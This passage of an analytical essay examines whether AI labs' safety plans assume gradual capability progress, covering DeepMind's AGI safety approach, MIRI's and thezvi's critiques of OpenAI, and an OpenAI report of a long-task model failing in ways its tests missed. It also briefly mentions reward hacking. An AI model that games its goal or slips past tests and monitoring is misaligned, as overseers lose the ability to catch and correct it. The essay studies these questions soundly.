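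Finally, they considered specific arguments that AI will make a sudden jump and found them weak, as Christiano and Katja Grace had. They took most seriously the argument that a model's reasoning might become coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once. They answered that other technologies have thresholds too, yet rarely make large jumps. This repeats their first reason, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks intelligence is unlike other technologies.

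The plan can work despite some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model might suddenly become excellent at finding software flaws but still be unable to plan an attack. Most serious harms require a long series of steps that all succeed, so the model's other weaknesses would limit the damage.

Approximate continuity allows DeepMind to test its methods as models improve, and to prepare for the abilities it can foresee over the next several increases in scale. If that assumption were wrong and a single step led from chatbots to AI that made all human work obsolete, Shah and colleagues thought they would very likely have missed some major problem. Less extreme jumps would require wider safety margins, and if progress became unpredictable enough, adequate protection would become impractical.

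They treated the resemblance claim as a separate assumption that could fail in its own ways. If current methods stall, much of their research loses its relevance, but most of the danger goes away too. If a new method replaces current ones, many of their plans will no longer fit and they will have to rethink their whole approach. They argued that such a replacement was unlikely in the next five years, because current methods were still improving and had most of the money and trained people, and they knew of no rival that came close.

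They made only part of the transfer claim. They expected that people with AI assistance could oversee moderately more capable systems, and left superintelligence to later research. In its earlier work on reward modeling, DeepMind had aimed for methods that would keep working for superhuman agents.

In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) asked Albanie, who contributed mainly to the section on assumptions, how a plan based on repeated testing could work if progress became very fast. Suppose DeepMind's safeguards will hold until research effort has doubled, and its staff start work on the next set when effort has grown by 30%. They have about seven and a half months to finish if effort doubles every year, but only 19 days if it doubles every month.

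Albanie agreed that AI would have to do much of the safety work at that speed. If nobody could be confident in the result, he said, development would have to stop. So the plan allows for fast progress, but it depends on a company that will stop when it can't keep up, and competition makes that harder.

The definition also makes the assumption hard for outsiders to check. Public test scores show that Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of models from two months earlier. To decide whether this was a jump in DeepMind's sense, an outsider would need to know how much computing power, data and research went into each model.

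### MIRI's complaint about OpenAI

A month before DeepMind's paper, a writer at MIRI, who was not speaking for the whole institute, criticised OpenAI in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* for being unclear about what it meant by "continuous". Forecasters usually call progress continuous if it follows the trend they would have predicted from past data. But OpenAI also expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The MIRI writer thought this prediction reasonable but doubted that anyone could reach it by extending existing trends.

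The MIRI writer also rejected the idea that OpenAI could have meant "slow and gradual", because centuries of change in a few years would be neither slow nor gradual. This objection goes a little further than OpenAI's statement that AGI's transformative impact would *start* within a few years. Even so, a reader of OpenAI's page can't tell how fast the company expects the change to be, or what made it change its mind.

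DeepMind's definition would remove the apparent contradiction, since progress can be smooth relative to research effort and still be extremely fast in calendar time. The definition doesn't address MIRI's more important objection, that being able to predict a disaster doesn't make it less dangerous.

The MIRI writer's other main criticism was that OpenAI's plan relied on unproven assumptions, above all that a powerful AI could solve alignment for the company. Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be to do this, how capable it has to be to cause a catastrophe, or which level comes first. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its existing techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", yet in 2025 it used an experiment from 2022 to illustrate methods that scale. OpenAI conceded that using AI to align superintelligence was "not yet proven", so the disagreement is mostly about who has to prove what before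 development continues. The MIRI writer put that burden on the company, which is reasonable if a mistake could kill everyone.

The MIRI response is less convincing as an argument about the pace of progress. Its main evidence that theory can guide decisions is the power humans have gained over less intelligent animals, many of which died out when people reached their region. This suggests that a much smarter AI could be dangerous, but it doesn't show whether AI will become that smart in one step or many, or whether tests at the earlier steps would give enough warning.

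### When "safer" turns into "expected"

Even if gradual AI progress would be safer, that is no reason to expect it. OpenAI came close to treating it as one in 2025, when it justified iterative deployment by describing how developers should behave "in the continuous world". The description is sensible if progress is gradual, but it gives no reason to think that progress will be. On the same page, OpenAI called the steady improvement of past models "an advantage for safety". That may be true, but it is a judgement about the past, and OpenAI was using it to support a policy for the future.

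In a review of the same page, thezvi accepted iterative deployment for now but thought the assumption behind it was far too strong. He listed GPT-3, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research (OpenAI's research agent) among the releases that may already have been abrupt changes. He did not compare any of them with an earlier trend, so the list mainly shows that two readers can interpret the same history differently. His more useful point is that the same ability that makes old safeguards fail may also make their failure more dangerous.

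OpenAI separated preference from expectation more clearly in "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023), where it favored a slow takeoff but expected the final stages to be fast. It also suggested that reaching AGI sooner could help slow the takeoff, because a new system would have less unused computing power to exploit. This is at least a reason to think that a developer's choices can affect the pace.

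Companies also have some control over how gradual progress looks to the public. If one training run produces a very large improvement, a company can release it in five smaller steps over a year. This gives teachers and governments time to adapt, but the company's own researchers still have to deal with the whole improvement at once.

A company's experience can be hard to count as evidence for or against the premise of gradual progress. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

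The limited trial did find the faults, so that conclusion is partly justified. But the old tests had not worked for a new kind of model, which is evidence against relying on lessons from earlier systems. OpenAI could also have counted a smooth trial as evidence for iterative deployment. A better test would be for staff to predict the failures before each trial, then count how many failures they had not predicted.

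### Why adopt a premise without arguing for it?

The simplest explanation is that researchers can experiment only on systems that exist. If this was their reason, we would expect them to say so and to work on current systems even when they doubted that the lessons would last. There is evidence of both. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Some of Anthropic's researchers expected extremely capable AI to pose qualitatively different problems, but they still began with language models. Shah and colleagues added that nobody can plan for AI without some basic idea of how engineers will build it. This explanation has the best support, but it mostly concerns the resemblance claim, because someone who studies current models only because no others exist doesn't need a view about jumps in capability.

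Safety researchers also had to persuade machine-learning colleagues, many of whom distrusted talk of superintelligence. This could explain why *Concrete Problems* avoids the subject of takeoff altogether. The paper cites critics of speculative discussion and says it is "usually most productive" to describe accidents in terms of modern machine learning. Letters or recollections in which researchers discuss how to word a paper for that audience would be stronger evidence of this motive. The motive doesn't explain why OpenAI later stated an opinion about the pace of progress without giving its reasons, since sceptical colleagues would have wanted to see them.

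Perhaps nobody argued for the premise because the work was worth doing whether or not progress was gradual. Some projects support this explanation, because they produced something that would be valuable even if AI then advanced suddenly or changed completely. The description of reward hacking applies to almost any system that pursues an imperfect goal, and OpenAI's early samples from GPT-2 helped others build detectors. The explanation fits the documents graded "avoided". It fits the six that require gradual progress much less well, because a chain of agents that supervise each other, or a series of releases, loses much of its value after a large jump. Leike and colleagues themselves wrote that an alignment method that doesn't scale with the agents "can only serve as a stopgap".

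People also tend not to argue for what everyone around them believes. If the staff took gradual progress for granted, there should be earlier statements of that belief and few signs of disagreement. Christiano did argue for gradual progress in 2018, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said in 2019 that he expected a more gradual world. Albanie told Filan that some of DeepMind's assumptions had been implicit in its research, and that writing them down had made him ask what evidence supported them. He was describing recent work, so this is only weak evidence about 2018.

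Researchers at the labs disagreed about continuity, however. Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2017 about possibly waking up to AGI, and OpenAI says it used to expect a discontinuous moment. In 2022, members of DeepMind's alignment team still differed over whether capabilities would rise smoothly. A shared belief in continuity may therefore explain why particular researchers saw no need to argue for it, but it can't explain a whole company's position.

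The least flattering explanation is that companies needed to release products and wanted a safety argument for doing so. The MIRI writer suspected something like this: OpenAI often acts in ways that its earlier opinions would have condemned, so it needs to have changed its mind about something, which has put it in a "PR corner". thezvi pointed out that ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a rush of interest and spending and to help turn OpenAI into a product company, neither of which depends on whether progress is continuous.

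The timing partly supports this explanation, since OpenAI argued more strongly for release as a way to make AI safe once it had begun selling access to GPT-3. But commercial pressure can't be the source of the premise, because the Charter mentioned broad effects before AGI two years before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, and DeepMind's reward modeling relied on gradual progress in 2018, with no product to defend. Commercial pressure could more plausibly explain why OpenAI grew more confident without giving new reasons. Records showing that staff chose a release date before writing the safety case would be strong evidence for this, but the public evidence consists only of the timing and critics' suspicions.
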